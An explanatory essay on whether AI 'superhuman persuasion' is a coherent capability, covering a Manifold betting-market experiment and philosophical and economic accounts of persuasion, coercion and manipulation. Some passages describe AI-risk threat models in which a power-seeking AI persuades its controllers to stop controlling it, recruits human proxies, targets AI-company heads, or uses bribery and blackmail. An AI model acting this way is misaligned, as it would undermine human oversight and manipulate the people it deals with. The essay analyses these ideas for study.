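# Superhuman persuasion: whether it is a coherent capability, and how it differs from ordinary persuasion and from coercion

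## What the dispute is about

Superhuman persuasion, often shortened to superpersuasion, is the supposed ability of an AI system to change what people believe or do more effectively than humans can. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, speculated in 2023 that AI might reach it before overtaking people in many other fields. Some writers on AI risk expect that a capable enough system could persuade most of the people meant to control it to stop doing so. Critics doubt that persuasion can improve that far beyond the human level, or complain that nobody has defined the term. The complaint about definition is often about whether bribes and threats count. These change what people do, sometimes very reliably, but they work because of what the briber or blackmailer can deliver, and it is unclear whether an AI that used them would be showing any skill at persuasion.

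### The Manifold market

In the spring of 2025, after an update had briefly made ChatGPT overly flattering, people online were arguing about how persuasive such systems could become. Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, how anyone could test for superhuman persuasion. Yudkowsky suggested, in jest, a market whose creator would have to resolve it NO unless an AI persuaded them to resolve it YES. Resolving a market means declaring its outcome, which settles the bets. The writer of Manifold's weekly newsletter then created a version in which the site's human users would do the persuading, to provide a benchmark for AI.

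Users could try any method short of violence or other crimes. The creator warned that he would probably disclose any bribes, that a rival might make him a better offer, and that he already owned too much mana, the site's currency, for more of it to tempt him. He promised to try very hard to resolve the market NO. He later estimated that when the market opened, he had about an 80% chance of holding out.

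A couple of hundred traders joined, and many of them lobbied him for whichever answer they had bet on. They first threatened to leave bad ratings, and he announced that he did not negotiate with terrorists. Bribes in mana failed, as he had said they would. Users later threatened that if he resolved NO, they would publish dangerous information, eat large amounts of meat to spite the vegans, or donate to the re-election campaign of the Republican politician Marjorie Taylor Greene, and one man threatened to cut off his own toes.

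Several people also offered cat pictures, which image generators had made nearly worthless. Another user promised to take supplies to an orphanage in Vietnam if the market resolved YES and to spend the money on drugs if it resolved NO. Someone who had read through the creator's Twitter account made more appealing offers, including large donations to effective charities and a sprawling game of hide-and-seek at a conference he was about to attend. The creator conceded that $10,000 in donations that would not otherwise have happened would certainly be enough. That seemed a lot for a play-money market, and the discussion died down.

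They went quiet except for a user called Tony, who posted long messages every day, aggressive one day and conciliatory the next. Tony used AI to write more of them and to search the creator's online presence for personal details to include. When one of Tony's lizards fell ill, he used that in his messages too. The creator eventually met Tony at a local forecasting meetup, where he turned out to be pleasant and quite normal. The messages had to do with a side bet between Tony and his son.

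On the last day of June, several users pledged large donations, and Tony made a final appeal, saying the result would go down in his family's lore. The creator resolved the market YES. The donors honoured all the large pledges, and donations came to roughly $4,000, though the creator guessed that about half the money might have gone to charity anyway. He gave Tony most of the credit.

He concluded that persuasion is thermostatic, meaning that pressure from one side provokes pressure from the other. For example, if one camp could bribe him, its opponents could too. He also thought that the persuasion worth fearing, which gets people to do what they have deliberately decided not to do, is slow and complicated, and that surveys in which participants rate paragraphs of text will never capture it. Finally, he judged that the AI systems of 2025 were not superhuman at it, and that beating bored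 undergraduates at persuasion in a chat window proved as little as beating randomly chosen people at chess.

A commenter offered peer pressure as a counterexample to the thermostat analogy. One person urges a friend to have a beer, others join in, and soon the whole table is chanting and nobody pushes back. The objection seems right, and it limits the first conclusion to disputes where both sides have a stake and know about each other, as they did on Manifold. The verdict on AI is out of date. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that by June 2026, AI systems had out-persuaded expert humans in controlled studies and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

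### Who persuades, the AI or the cash?

A deeper objection came from one commenter, who thought the market had revealed only the creator's price, and that the price was low. The commenter argued that the $4,000 had persuaded him, not the cat pictures or a stranger's family joke, and that an experiment isn't very good if anyone with $4,000 can buy its result. A more stubborn person running the same market would have resolved it NO and drawn the opposite lessons. The creator denied that he had given in cheaply, and asked whether it would have been respectable to give in for $50,000, for $500,000, or to someone in his bedroom with a credible threat to hurt him.

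The commenter is surely right that one man's surrender is weak evidence about other people, especially when that man wrote the rules, judged the outcome and could have switched off his notifications at any time. The claim about the money is weaker. The creator had named $10,000 in additional donations as a sum that would settle the matter, but he gave in for about $4,000, only half of which he estimated was additional. Perhaps Tony and the guilt persuaded him to accept less. Or perhaps $10,000 was a round number well above his real minimum, and people are not very good at reporting what persuaded them.

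The same commenter then proposed a cleaner case, in which Claude Opus 4, at the time a leading model from the AI company Anthropic, is given $10,000 and told to persuade the creator. The commenter predicted that it would try to bribe him and succeed. The creator asked whether the AI or the cash would then be doing the persuading, and most of the later argument depends on the answer. He had no firm answer himself. He suggested measuring dollars spent per unit of persuasion, but admitted that he had no idea how to define the unit. He said he would take it as some evidence of superhuman skill if an AI could get the same result from him with $30 of computing and a cute piece of string sent by post.

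### Some terms

It is hard to answer him when the same word covers both what the AI says and what it pays. *Influence* is the general term for anything one agent does that changes what another believes, wants or does. If a woman paints her fence and this leads the whole street to paint theirs, she has influenced her neighbours without saying anything.

*Persuasion* has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means changing how a person sees or weighs their options without changing the consequences of those options. A friend who points out that the train is quicker than driving persuades in this sense, because the train was already quicker. In the broad sense, persuasion is any influence delivered through communication, including bribes, threats and lies, so a friend who says "take the train and I'll buy your ticket" is also persuading.

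That friend has a little *material leverage*, the power to make someone better or worse off depending on what they do. Leverage can come from money, force, secrets, position or access. A landlord has leverage over a tenant who wants to renew the lease, even if neither mentions it. An *incentive* is a reward or penalty that someone attaches to a choice and is able to deliver, such as the free tenth coffee a café promises.

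*Coercion* is getting someone to act by credibly threatening to make them worse off than some *baseline*, the situation used for comparison. A mugging victim's baseline is walking home unhurt with their wallet, and both of the mugger's alternatives are worse than that. Some accounts also count direct force as coercion, and philosophers disagree about how to set the baseline in harder cases. They disagree even more about how to define *manipulation*, but it is roughly influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that works by trickery, pressure or impairing a person's reasoning. For example, a seller who invents a rival buyer to hurry a customer is manipulating the customer.

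Not all AI researchers divide these categories this way. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, also make influence the widest category, and they separate persuasion from coercion because persuasion appeals to a person's own thinking. But they treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion that leaves its target feeling "played", and deception as a kind of manipulation. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) collect several earlier definitions, including Burtell and Woodside's definition of AI persuasion as "a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their ...". That definition doesn't exclude bribery, because a believable bribe makes its target believe that money will follow. To exclude bribery, a definition has to depend on whether the options themselves have changed, as the narrow sense does. Even then, a liar who promises $10,000 without intending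 to pay is an awkward case, because he has changed only how the options look.

### Three positions

Some people count bribery, blackmail and deception as superhuman persuasion. One forum commenter thought for a year and a half that superpersuasion made no sense, having pictured ordinary talk that somehow led to agreement. A friend then explained that the word covered all of these methods, as well as hypnosis and drugs. The commenter decided that the word was accurate but self-defeating, since outsiders don't understand it to include all of that. A reader of the Manifold story argued that the most effective way to get people to do something is to bribe or blackmail them and make them believe you will follow through, which doesn't require convincing anyone that the act is good. On this view, an AI that can uncover everyone's secrets, fears and desires will almost automatically become vastly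 superhuman at persuasion. This broad definition has practical appeal, because someone whose job is to protect a password has failed if an employee leaks it, whether the employee was charmed or paid.

Others hold that only talk counts, and some of them still believe in superpersuasion. One of them, replying to the commenter who had changed sides, pointed to salespeople, politicians and cult leaders who already produce that puzzling agreement in some of their listeners. None of them can persuade most people, the reply argued, but most people are susceptible to somebody, so a system that combined all their strengths could persuade most people most of the time. In another thread, a commenter asked what separates persuasion from trade and tentatively suggested that a persuader offers nothing in return. By that test, the charity pledges on Manifold were trade, but Tony's appeal to family lore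 was persuasion, because he offered no payment and only described something that would follow from a YES anyway.

A third view counts skilled use of leverage as persuasive ability, but not crude force or payment. The market's creator leaned this way, though he never stated it as a definition. He wrote that a benchmark for AI persuasion does not mean very much if it amounts to how much money the AI has for bribes, and that an AI would be nothing to fear if it sold a few thousand dollars' worth of snacks from a vending machine and spent the proceeds on some trivial concession from him. Yet he had also found that bribery worked far better in combination with other methods. On this view, it took skill to notice that a man indifferent to mana could be swayed by donations to charity, but not to have donors with money. Another commenter argued that bribers run out of money, whereas less than $100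 of computing per person should be able to win over a substantial fraction of people. Measuring how much the skill adds would require a *resource-matched comparison*, in which the persuaders have the same money, access, time and information, which was far from the case in the Manifold market.

### What kind, and how much

These positions are all about what kind of influence people mean. How much of it would be "superhuman" is a separate question, but the dispute often confuses the two. People who say superpersuasion is obviously possible because everyone has a price are using the broad sense, without specifying how much influence would be superhuman. A credible offer of a million dollars in cryptocurrency is as tempting from a person as from a machine, so an AI that makes one has not outdone anyone. People who say superpersuasion is obviously impossible, because no speech could talk just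 anyone into just anything, are using the narrow sense and setting nearly the highest possible threshold for "superhuman". The creator's remark about chess concerned only the amount, while his question about the cash concerned only the kind and would be just as hard to answer if the AI holding the $10,000 were a mediocre talker.

The kinds of influence that count as persuasion also affect what is measured. If bribes count, a ranking of persuaders will partly reflect their budgets. A comparison of talk alone has to exclude the effect of money, and it still needs a standard for "superhuman", which could be outperforming typical people, outperforming the best human persuaders, or being close to irresistible.

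The kind of influence matters for AI risk because an AI system running on a server has no body, and no money unless somebody gives it some or lets it earn some. It would have to begin with words, pictures or sound, and get people to supply the rest. *slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, describes how an AI seeking power might pick a human proxy, or more realistically several, and back whichever ones made progress. According to the essay, a superintelligent system would find many willing followers "even ignoring monetary incentives", and the heads of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets. One commenter cautioned that persuasion often depends on more than words, since a sentence that works from a large, frightening man may not work from a child, or from something the listener takes to be an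 AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further and argues that the AI would not be like a salesman, because people will have good reason to trust the systems they work with.

If any of this is right, the system would gain leverage later, as its followers brought money and access. The worry therefore remains even if the definition excludes bribery. If the definition includes bribery, someone still has to explain how the system got its first $10,000.

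## Philosophical accounts of persuasion, threats, offers and manipulation

Persuasion in the narrow sense excludes bribes and threats because they change the consequences of a choice. Philosophers have examined this exclusion in several ways, but most were trying to define coercion or manipulation and treated persuasion as an uncontroversial contrast.

### Gorgias and Aristotle

In the late fifth century BC Gorgias, a Sicilian teacher of public speaking, wrote a short speech defending Helen, whom the Greeks blamed for the Trojan War because she had left her husband for Paris. His *Encomium of Helen* considers four possible explanations for her leaving: the gods willed it, Paris took her by force, he persuaded her, or she fell in love. Gorgias argues that she is innocent in every case. He calls speech a mighty ruler with a tiny, invisible body, able to end fear and grief and to stir up joy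 and pity, and he compares its effect on the soul to the effect of drugs on the body. He concludes that a persuader compels, so Helen deserves no more blame if Paris persuaded her than if he took her by force.

If Gorgias is right, there is no difference between persuasion and coercion. But he also concedes that speech would have much less power if people remembered the whole past, understood the present and could foresee the future. Most people can't, so they rely on opinion, which is often unreliable. Even on his account, then, speech works differently from force, because it depends on gaps in what the audience knows, while an abductor can succeed however much the victim knows. He may not have meant the argument very seriously, since he ends by calling the speech his own amusement.

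In the next century, Aristotle's *Rhetoric* divided the means of persuasion into two kinds. The speaker has to devise the first kind, which consists of appearing trustworthy, putting the listeners in a certain mood, and arguing the case. The second kind already exists and the speaker merely uses it, as with laws, witnesses, contracts, oaths and testimony given under torture.

Aristotle was separating what the speaker contributes from what the speaker happens to have available. Although his list mentions torture, this isn't quite an early version of the contrast between persuasion and coercion. The people tortured were witnesses, usually slaves, rather than jurors, and the contracts were evidence to put before a court, not offers to pay it. His distinction is closer to the view that using leverage well is a skill but having it is not. Aristotle also thought that the job of rhetoric was to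 find whatever means of persuasion a case allowed, not to win every time. A brilliant speaker can lose to a dull one who has a signed contract, just as a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover.

### Nozick's definition of coercion

Modern philosophers have put more effort into the other side of the line. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) influenced almost everything that analytic philosophers later wrote on the subject. He wanted to know exactly when it is true that one person, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing some action A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on coercion, gives his answer in a slightly simplified form. P coerces Q if and only if all of the following hold:

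1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P communicates something to Q.
3. The message indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the message credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

Suppose a woman doesn't report a theft because the thief has said he will burn her car if she does. All six conditions hold, so he has coerced her. If she calls the police anyway, the fifth fails, and by Nozick's definition he has only tried to coerce her. If she keeps quiet because he is her cousin and she never meant to report him, the sixth fails.

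A university handout, *Coercion* (2026), explains how Nozick reached his conditions by repairing an earlier definition from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Suppose someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot, but the listener takes it as a warning about a loose rock overhead and stands still. Nobody has coerced the listener, so Nozick required Q to know that P is making a threat. Another listener might understand the threat but comply only to avoid upsetting the man who made it, so Nozick also required Q to act in order to avoid the threatened consequence.

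The handout's next case is a robber who has bet that his victim will refuse to pay. He hopes to fail, but if the victim hands over the money, the robber has still coerced the victim. Nozick therefore dropped the requirement that P wants Q to comply, which the simplified list keeps, and required instead that part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence be that it makes Q's alternative worse. In the last case, a bored listener says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." The talker stops, but he would have lost only his audience by going on. Nozick didn't think this was coercion, so he added the requirement that Q must expect to end up worse off by defying P.

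The condition about P's reasons also separates threats from warnings. A teacher tells a lazy student that he is going to fail, hoping to frighten him into working. She is warning him, because she would fail him for bad work whether or not the prospect frightened him, and she didn't choose failure to make laziness unattractive. Critics can reply that she spoke in order to change his behaviour, which is also why people make threats. Still, the student was going to fail before she said anything, whereas the thief's victim had no reason to fear for her car until he threatened it. Courts have to draw a similar line between predictions and threats.

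### Threats, offers and the baseline

With small changes, Nozick's conditions would also describe a sale. Threats and ordinary offers both have the form "I will bring about C if and only if you do A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "your money or your life" could come from a mugger or from a pharmaceutical company. The usual way to tell threats from offers is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline, meaning what would normally happen. The mugger's victim would rather lose her money than get hurt, and people who keep their money don't normally get hurt, so the mugger is making a threat. A travel agent's customer would rather have the holiday than not, but people don't normally get free holidays, so the agent is making an offer.

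Philosophers call a proposal a "throffer" if it would leave the recipient better off than the baseline for complying and worse off for refusing. By this test, throffers count as threats. The Manifold user who promised to buy supplies for an orphanage after a YES and drugs after a NO came close to making a throffer, at least if the market's creator minded about the drugs. If the user was going to buy the drugs anyway, the proposal was just an offer.

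Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and *expected* can mean either predicted or morally required. The choice of meaning usually makes no difference, but Nozick invented a case in which it does. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with anything the slave has done. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer relative to what anyone would predict, since the slave would have been beaten anyway, but a threat relative to how the owner ought to treat him. Most people feel that the slave acts under threat, and Nozick agreed. He proposed that when the predicted and moral baselines differ, one should use whichever the recipient prefers.

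Other philosophers have found this unstable. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the two baselines diverge, and proposed using them every time. But people would prefer free electricity, so Gorr's baseline seems to make a power company coercive when it cuts off customers who don't pay. Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline instead. On his account, P threatens Q if refusing would leave Q worse off than Q ought to be, and the threat coerces only if Q has no reasonable choice but to give in. This avoids the problem with the power company, but it has trouble with a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot". Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that philosophers who keep morality out of the definition count the officer's threat as coercive even though it is legitimate.

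Harry Frankfurt criticized the predicted baseline. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they expected to be, but he is only making them a worse offer. According to a second handout from the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026), Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is roughly what is left after removing the proposer's own contribution.

Some philosophers also think that offers can coerce. In an example from Joel Feinberg, a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment on the condition that the mother has sex with him. He didn't make the child ill, and refusing would leave the mother in the same position as before, but Feinberg thinks he coerces her because the alternative is unacceptable. David Zimmerman set a stricter condition, as Kiener explains: an offer coerces only if the person making it is also keeping the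 recipient from something better, like an employer who offers miserable wages while stopping people from finding work elsewhere.

This dispute is about where trade ends and coercion begins. However it is resolved, an incentive is still not persuasion in the narrow sense. Whichever baseline one chooses, the slave owner has changed the consequences of doing A. Before his proposal, the slave faced a beating whatever he did, and now he can avoid it by doing A. The millionaire has changed the mother's options too. Both changes can be identified by comparing the options with and without the proposal, without a theory of what slave owners owe to slaves. The narrow sense of persuasion therefore needs a much less contested baseline than coercion does. A writer can say that an AI's bribe isn't persuasion without first deciding whether the bribe was so large, or its target so desperate, that it amounted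 to coercion.

### The coercer's power

Scott Anderson thinks that philosophers since Nozick have concentrated on the victim of coercion when they should have concentrated on the coercer. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he notes that Nozick requires the coercer to threaten some consequence, intend the other person to know about it, and believe that the threat will work. A bookseller who "threatens" to keep his first edition of *On Liberty* unless the buyer pays more may well meet these conditions, and so may a child with a water pistol. Nozick can exclude them only by looking at how the threatened person's situation changes and how that person reacts. Anderson complains that this treats the coercer like a natural disaster, which sets the victim's options and then plays no further part. Real coercers choose their victims, look for weaknesses, and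 raise the threat when it isn't working. Giving in to them may only encourage them to come back.

Anderson argues that power also explains why threats work at all. Once a victim has refused, carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener and gains him nothing. For example, a blackmailer who publishes compromising photographs loses his hold over the victim and becomes easier to catch. A victim who realizes this should refuse, and a blackmailer who expects a refusal shouldn't bother making the threat. In Anderson's account, threats often succeed anyway because a much stronger side loses very little by punishing defiance, and the weaker side would be unwise to rely on it to stay perfectly rational when provoked.

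Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, named two ways of thinking about coercion. Nozick's successors take the "pressure" approach, which treats coercion as pressure on someone's will, usually from threats. Anderson prefers an older "enforcement" approach, which treats coercion as using a large difference in power to constrain what someone else can do. The enforcer may use threats, but may also grab people, handcuff them or lock them up, none of which Nozick counts as coercion. Aquinas, Hobbes and Kant all had something like enforcement in mind when they wrote about the state.

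Anderson seems right about why the robber succeeds and the child doesn't. His objection also matters for studying persuasion by AI, because it means the words exchanged are not enough to classify a case. "It would be a shame if your licence application ran into trouble" is sympathy from a neighbour, but from the head of the licensing office it can be a threat. To know whether an AI system had persuaded an official or pressured them, a researcher would have to know what the system controlled, or what the official thought it controlled.

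### Changing the options or changing the decision

Joseph Raz wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Many later writers have borrowed this contrast. Honest argument does neither, since it leaves the options alone and, if it goes well, improves the decision.

Raz's contrast supports the exclusion of bribes, although "interferes" is an odd word for offering someone more money. But it also groups persuasion in the narrow sense with manipulation, because both act on the decision. A con artist who makes a worthless investment look attractive changes how his victim sees her options without changing their consequences. He has persuaded her in the narrow sense, so a definition of superhuman persuasion needs a separate condition to exclude such cases.

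The philosopher David Enoch's work shows why we can't distinguish persuaders from coercers by saying that only persuaders give people reasons. Enoch (2011) opens *Giving Practical Reasons* by saying that he is writing a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't particularly interest the reader, so the reader has no reason to look at the draft. He then asks the reader to look at it, and the request gives the reader a reason to do so. To explain how a request can do this, Enoch distinguishes it from two more familiar ways of giving someone a reason.

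One way to give someone a reason is to point out one they already have, which Enoch calls epistemic reason-giving. Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review recent work, gives the example of someone about to do something rash, whose friend reminds her that she should be a good role model for her child. She already had that reason, and the friend only brought it to her attention.

The other is to change the facts so that a new reason arises, which Enoch calls triggering. When a grocer raises the price of milk, he gives his customers a reason to buy less of it without arguing with them or making them care more about money. *Reasons in Action v Triggering-Reasons*, a critical reply to Enoch, adds a shopper who buys one bottle instead of his usual two because milk has gone up and he wants to save money for a trip to South America. The new price matters to him only because he was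 already planning the trip.

The robber gives a reason in the same way as the grocer. His victim already had a reason to hand over her wallet if keeping it would get her killed, and he makes that condition true by pulling out a gun. She would be foolish to ignore the reason he gives her. Defining persuasion as giving reasons would therefore include the robber, the briber and the grocer. To exclude them, the definition would have to count only reasons that people already had.

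This comes close to the narrow sense of persuasion, and economists draw a related line between changing someone's beliefs and changing their payoffs. The match isn't exact because, as Aristotle noticed, people also persuade by setting a mood, without pointing out any reason. And a threat usually involves both of Enoch's familiar ways of giving a reason. The robber has to create the danger and tell his victim about it. If a passer-by tells her that a man with a gun round the corner will shoot anyone who doesn't pay, she learns much the same thing and may take the same precautions, but the passer-by hasn't threatened her, because someone else created the danger.

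Enoch's request for help with the draft is harder to classify. He treats requests as a special kind of triggering, which depends on what the asker intends and on background norms about how to respond to requests. Once he has asked, ignoring the draft also means turning down someone who asked for help. He has changed what one of the options amounts to simply by speaking, without any payment or threat.

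### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised 2026) begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. He has failed to persuade her with reasons, and he is unwilling to use force or coercion. He could still charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgment, or let her know he will sulk. People call all of these tactics manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what, if anything, the tactics have in common.

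Some say that manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a hidden message makes someone buy a Coke without thinking about it. Such advertising probably doesn't work nearly that well. By this definition, none of Irving's tactics would count as manipulation, because Tonya still deliberates when he makes her feel guilty. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum loosened the requirement and defined manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. That covers a surgeon who steers a patient towards an operation by mentioning its 90% survival rate and not its 10% death rate. It doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, because he hides neither the method nor the purpose. A still looser definition, which counts any influence that isn't rational, would include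 vivid pictures of what happens to people who text while driving, and even dressing up for a job interview.

Other accounts treat manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for example by giving the person a false belief or an emotion unsuited to the situation, or by drawing attention to something unimportant. Shakespeare's Iago does most of this to Othello. But nagging is a problem for this view too, and so is honest peer pressure. If a boy's friends really will think less of him for refusing a cigarette, they can tell him so without tricking him.

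The third idea is that manipulation is pressure too weak to be coercion. This explains nagging, sulking and the cigarette example well, but it fails for pure misdirection. If a car dealer chats about the stereo so that the buyer won't notice the rust, the buyer feels no pressure. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure accept this and say only that some manipulation works by pressure.

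The pressure account fits naturally with the idea of a continuum. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, imagined a doctor who wants a patient to take a drug. The doctor might convince the patient that it is medically necessary, or might coerce him. In between, the doctor might make clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient isn't convinced, but he is intimidated and wants a good relationship with his doctor, so he takes the drug. Faden, Beauchamp and King classify this as manipulation. Feinberg described a longer "spectrum of force", running from outright compulsion through coercion and manipulation to persuasion, enticement and simple requests.

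Feinberg ranked enticement as gentler than persuasion, so a modest bribe counts as less forceful than a good speech. That is plausible, but it shows that his spectrum measures how hard an influence is to resist, not whether it changes anyone's options. A ten-cent discount, for instance, changes a buyer's options but hardly affects what anyone buys. Convincing evidence that a bridge is about to collapse will keep almost everyone off it without changing the bridge. Gorgias conflated being hard to resist with changing people's options when he concluded that speech compels because it is powerful. If an AI could produce arguments that nobody could resist, that might be alarming, and we might hesitate to hold people responsible for what they did afterwards, but the AI still wouldn't have changed their options by threatening or paying them.

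Several philosophers have tried to bring trickery and pressure back under a single account of manipulation. Joel Rudinow defined manipulation disjunctively in 1978, as using deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Noggle argued in 2025 that both trickery and pressure work by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives the target a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets the target to act against their own better judgment, as when a parent buys a child a phone just to end the nagging. Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, denied that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. He thinks people call an influence manipulation when it resembles operating someone like a machine, which is a matter of degree. Noggle's suggestion is attractive, but a boy who gives in to peer pressure and takes a cigarette may value his friends' good opinion more than his lungs, so his choice may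 be bad without going against his own judgment.

For the question about incentives, it may be better to keep trickery and pressure separate. Trickery changes how the options look, so it counts as persuasion in the narrow sense. Irving's threat to sulk doesn't count, because it makes one of Tonya's options worse. Manipulation in the ordinary sense therefore includes some acts that are persuasion in the narrow sense and some that are not.

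### The bluffed threat

Suppose someone tells an employee that he has embarrassing photographs of her and will publish them unless she sends a password. The photographs don't exist. If she sends the password because of the threat, Nozick would say the sender has coerced her, because Nozick's conditions for coercion depend on what she believes and why she acts. He accepted the odd consequence that a successful bluff coerces someone who was in fact free to refuse.

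In the narrow sense of persuasion, however, the sender has persuaded her, because he changed only how her options look. Nothing would have happened to her if she had refused. If he had really had the photographs, the same message would have been a threat and not persuasion. Likewise, the liar who promises $10,000 is persuading in this sense, while the honest briber is not.

Anderson observes in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that a threatener sometimes hasn't decided what he will do if his target refuses. In that case there may be no fact yet about what refusing would bring, and no way for anyone, even the threatener, to say whether he has changed it.

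Anderson thinks that coercion depends on real power, so he has to explain bluffs, since a bluffer seems to have none. He says that bluffers borrow it from others. A fake handgun works because other people have real ones and have used them, whereas a robber who claimed that his water pistol was a death ray would fail because nobody has a real death ray. Anderson thinks several things keep bluffing in check. People with a reputation to protect have to carry out some of their threats, and a convincing bluff is difficult and dangerous to stage. Too much bluffing would also use up what he calls the "commons of coercive power", because targets would stop believing threats. This is a good account of why bluffs succeed, but it doesn't settle how to classify them, because most lies borrow credibility from somewhere, including those of a fake doctor who gives sincere-sounding advice and offers no reward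 for taking it.

A more promising approach is to look at what the target comes to believe. The employee believes that the sender will punish her for refusing, so she has the same reason to comply as she would if the photographs existed, and her case belongs with threats. The fake doctor's patient believes that a pill will cure him whatever the doctor does next, so his case is one of persuasion, although the persuasion is dishonest.

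This explains why people comply, but it would be a poor measure of ability. A system with no money that convinces someone it will pay them has used words alone to get what an honest briber would have to pay for. That skill is impressive and worrying, and a test of what a system can do with words alone should include it. A bluff can therefore be evidence of a system's skill with words without being evidence that it can change people's minds about whether an act is a good idea.

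### Rewards made of words

The doctor who let the patient know that he would be upset attached a penalty to refusing, even though he didn't offer money or threaten to withhold treatment. Incentives don't have to be material, and anyone who can talk can give praise, affection, contempt or silence. So the rule that only talk counts as persuasion differs from the rule that incentives don't count, although people arguing about AI often treat them as the same.

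Irving might tell Tonya that her friends will reject her if she does Y. He could use the same sentence to inform her, threaten her or lie to her. If her friends would reject her without his involvement, he is passing on information, even if it is unwelcome. If he means to turn them against her, he is threatening her. If they wouldn't care, he is lying.

Irving might instead say that he himself will be disappointed. Nozick's distinction between warnings and threats helps here. If Irving would be disappointed anyway and is just letting her know, he is like the teacher with the lazy student. If he puts on a display of disappointment to make Y less attractive to her, he has created the drawback and is using leverage. In practice it can be very hard to tell which he is doing, and people who sulk are often unsure themselves whether they are upset or trying to get their way.

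Philosophers disagree about whether social penalties such as disapproval can amount to coercion. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* stipulates that mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling are not coercion. John Stuart Mill used the word more widely in *On Liberty*, where he listed "the moral coercion of public opinion" alongside physical force and legal penalties. He argued that people who depend on the goodwill of others might as well be imprisoned as be prevented from earning a living. More recently, as Kiener reports, medical ethicists have debated whether family expectations can coerce someone into donating an organ to a relative. These disagreements are mostly about how severe a social penalty must be to count as coercion. Someone who thinks disapproval is too mild to be coercive can still accept that it is a penalty, in which case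 using it to get one's way isn't persuasion in the narrow sense.

Charm complicates this further. Suppose Irving is so delightful that Tonya comes to want to please him. He hasn't attached any condition to what she does, so far he has only changed what she cares about, which is persuasion in the narrow sense. But she now values his approval, and he can gain leverage over her by granting or withholding it. Anderson includes having the friendship of others in a short list of human powers, alongside strength and the control of wealth.

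An AI system that someone talks to every evening could acquire the same kind of power without any money, which makes it harder to design a comparison between persuaders with equal resources. If a chatbot starts as a person's trusted companion and its human rival starts as a stranger, the chatbot has a resource advantage, much as it would if the experimenters had given it money. If both start as strangers and the chatbot wins the person's affection over the following month, it seems fairer to attribute that to skill.

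## Economic models that separate informing from paying

Enoch contrasted a friend who points out a reason with a grocer who creates one by raising his prices. Economists draw nearly the same contrast and can quantify it. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, starts from the usual assumption that behaviour depends on people's preferences, technology and information. Anyone who wants to change behaviour can therefore change the incentives, make the desired action easier, or change what people know. A city that wants fewer drivers to hit cyclists with their car doors could fine drivers who do, teach drivers to open the door with their right hand so that they turn and look, or tell them how often these collisions happen. Kamenica uses "persuasion" only for the last of these, providing information.

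He puts payments and threats of violence together under incentives, so he doesn't need a baseline to tell them apart.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the standard model. A sender wants a receiver to do something, and both start with the same beliefs about whether some claim is true. The sender chooses a rule for producing evidence, which fixes how likely each result is if the claim is true and if it is false. He commits to the rule in advance and can't hide or alter the result. The receiver knows the rule, updates her beliefs by Bayes's theorem, and does whatever is then best for her. The sender can't pay her or change her payoffs in any other way, so the model covers persuasion only in the narrow sense of influencing what she does by changing what she believes.

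The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" has a prosecutor as the sender and a judge as the receiver. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely (the model assumes she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour). The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. If he presents no evidence, she always acquits. If he always uncovers the whole truth, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty.

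He can do better with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the result is "guilty", the judge knows that the chance the defendant did it is exactly 50%, and she convicts. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of them did it and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her decision is reasonable, because her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everybody.

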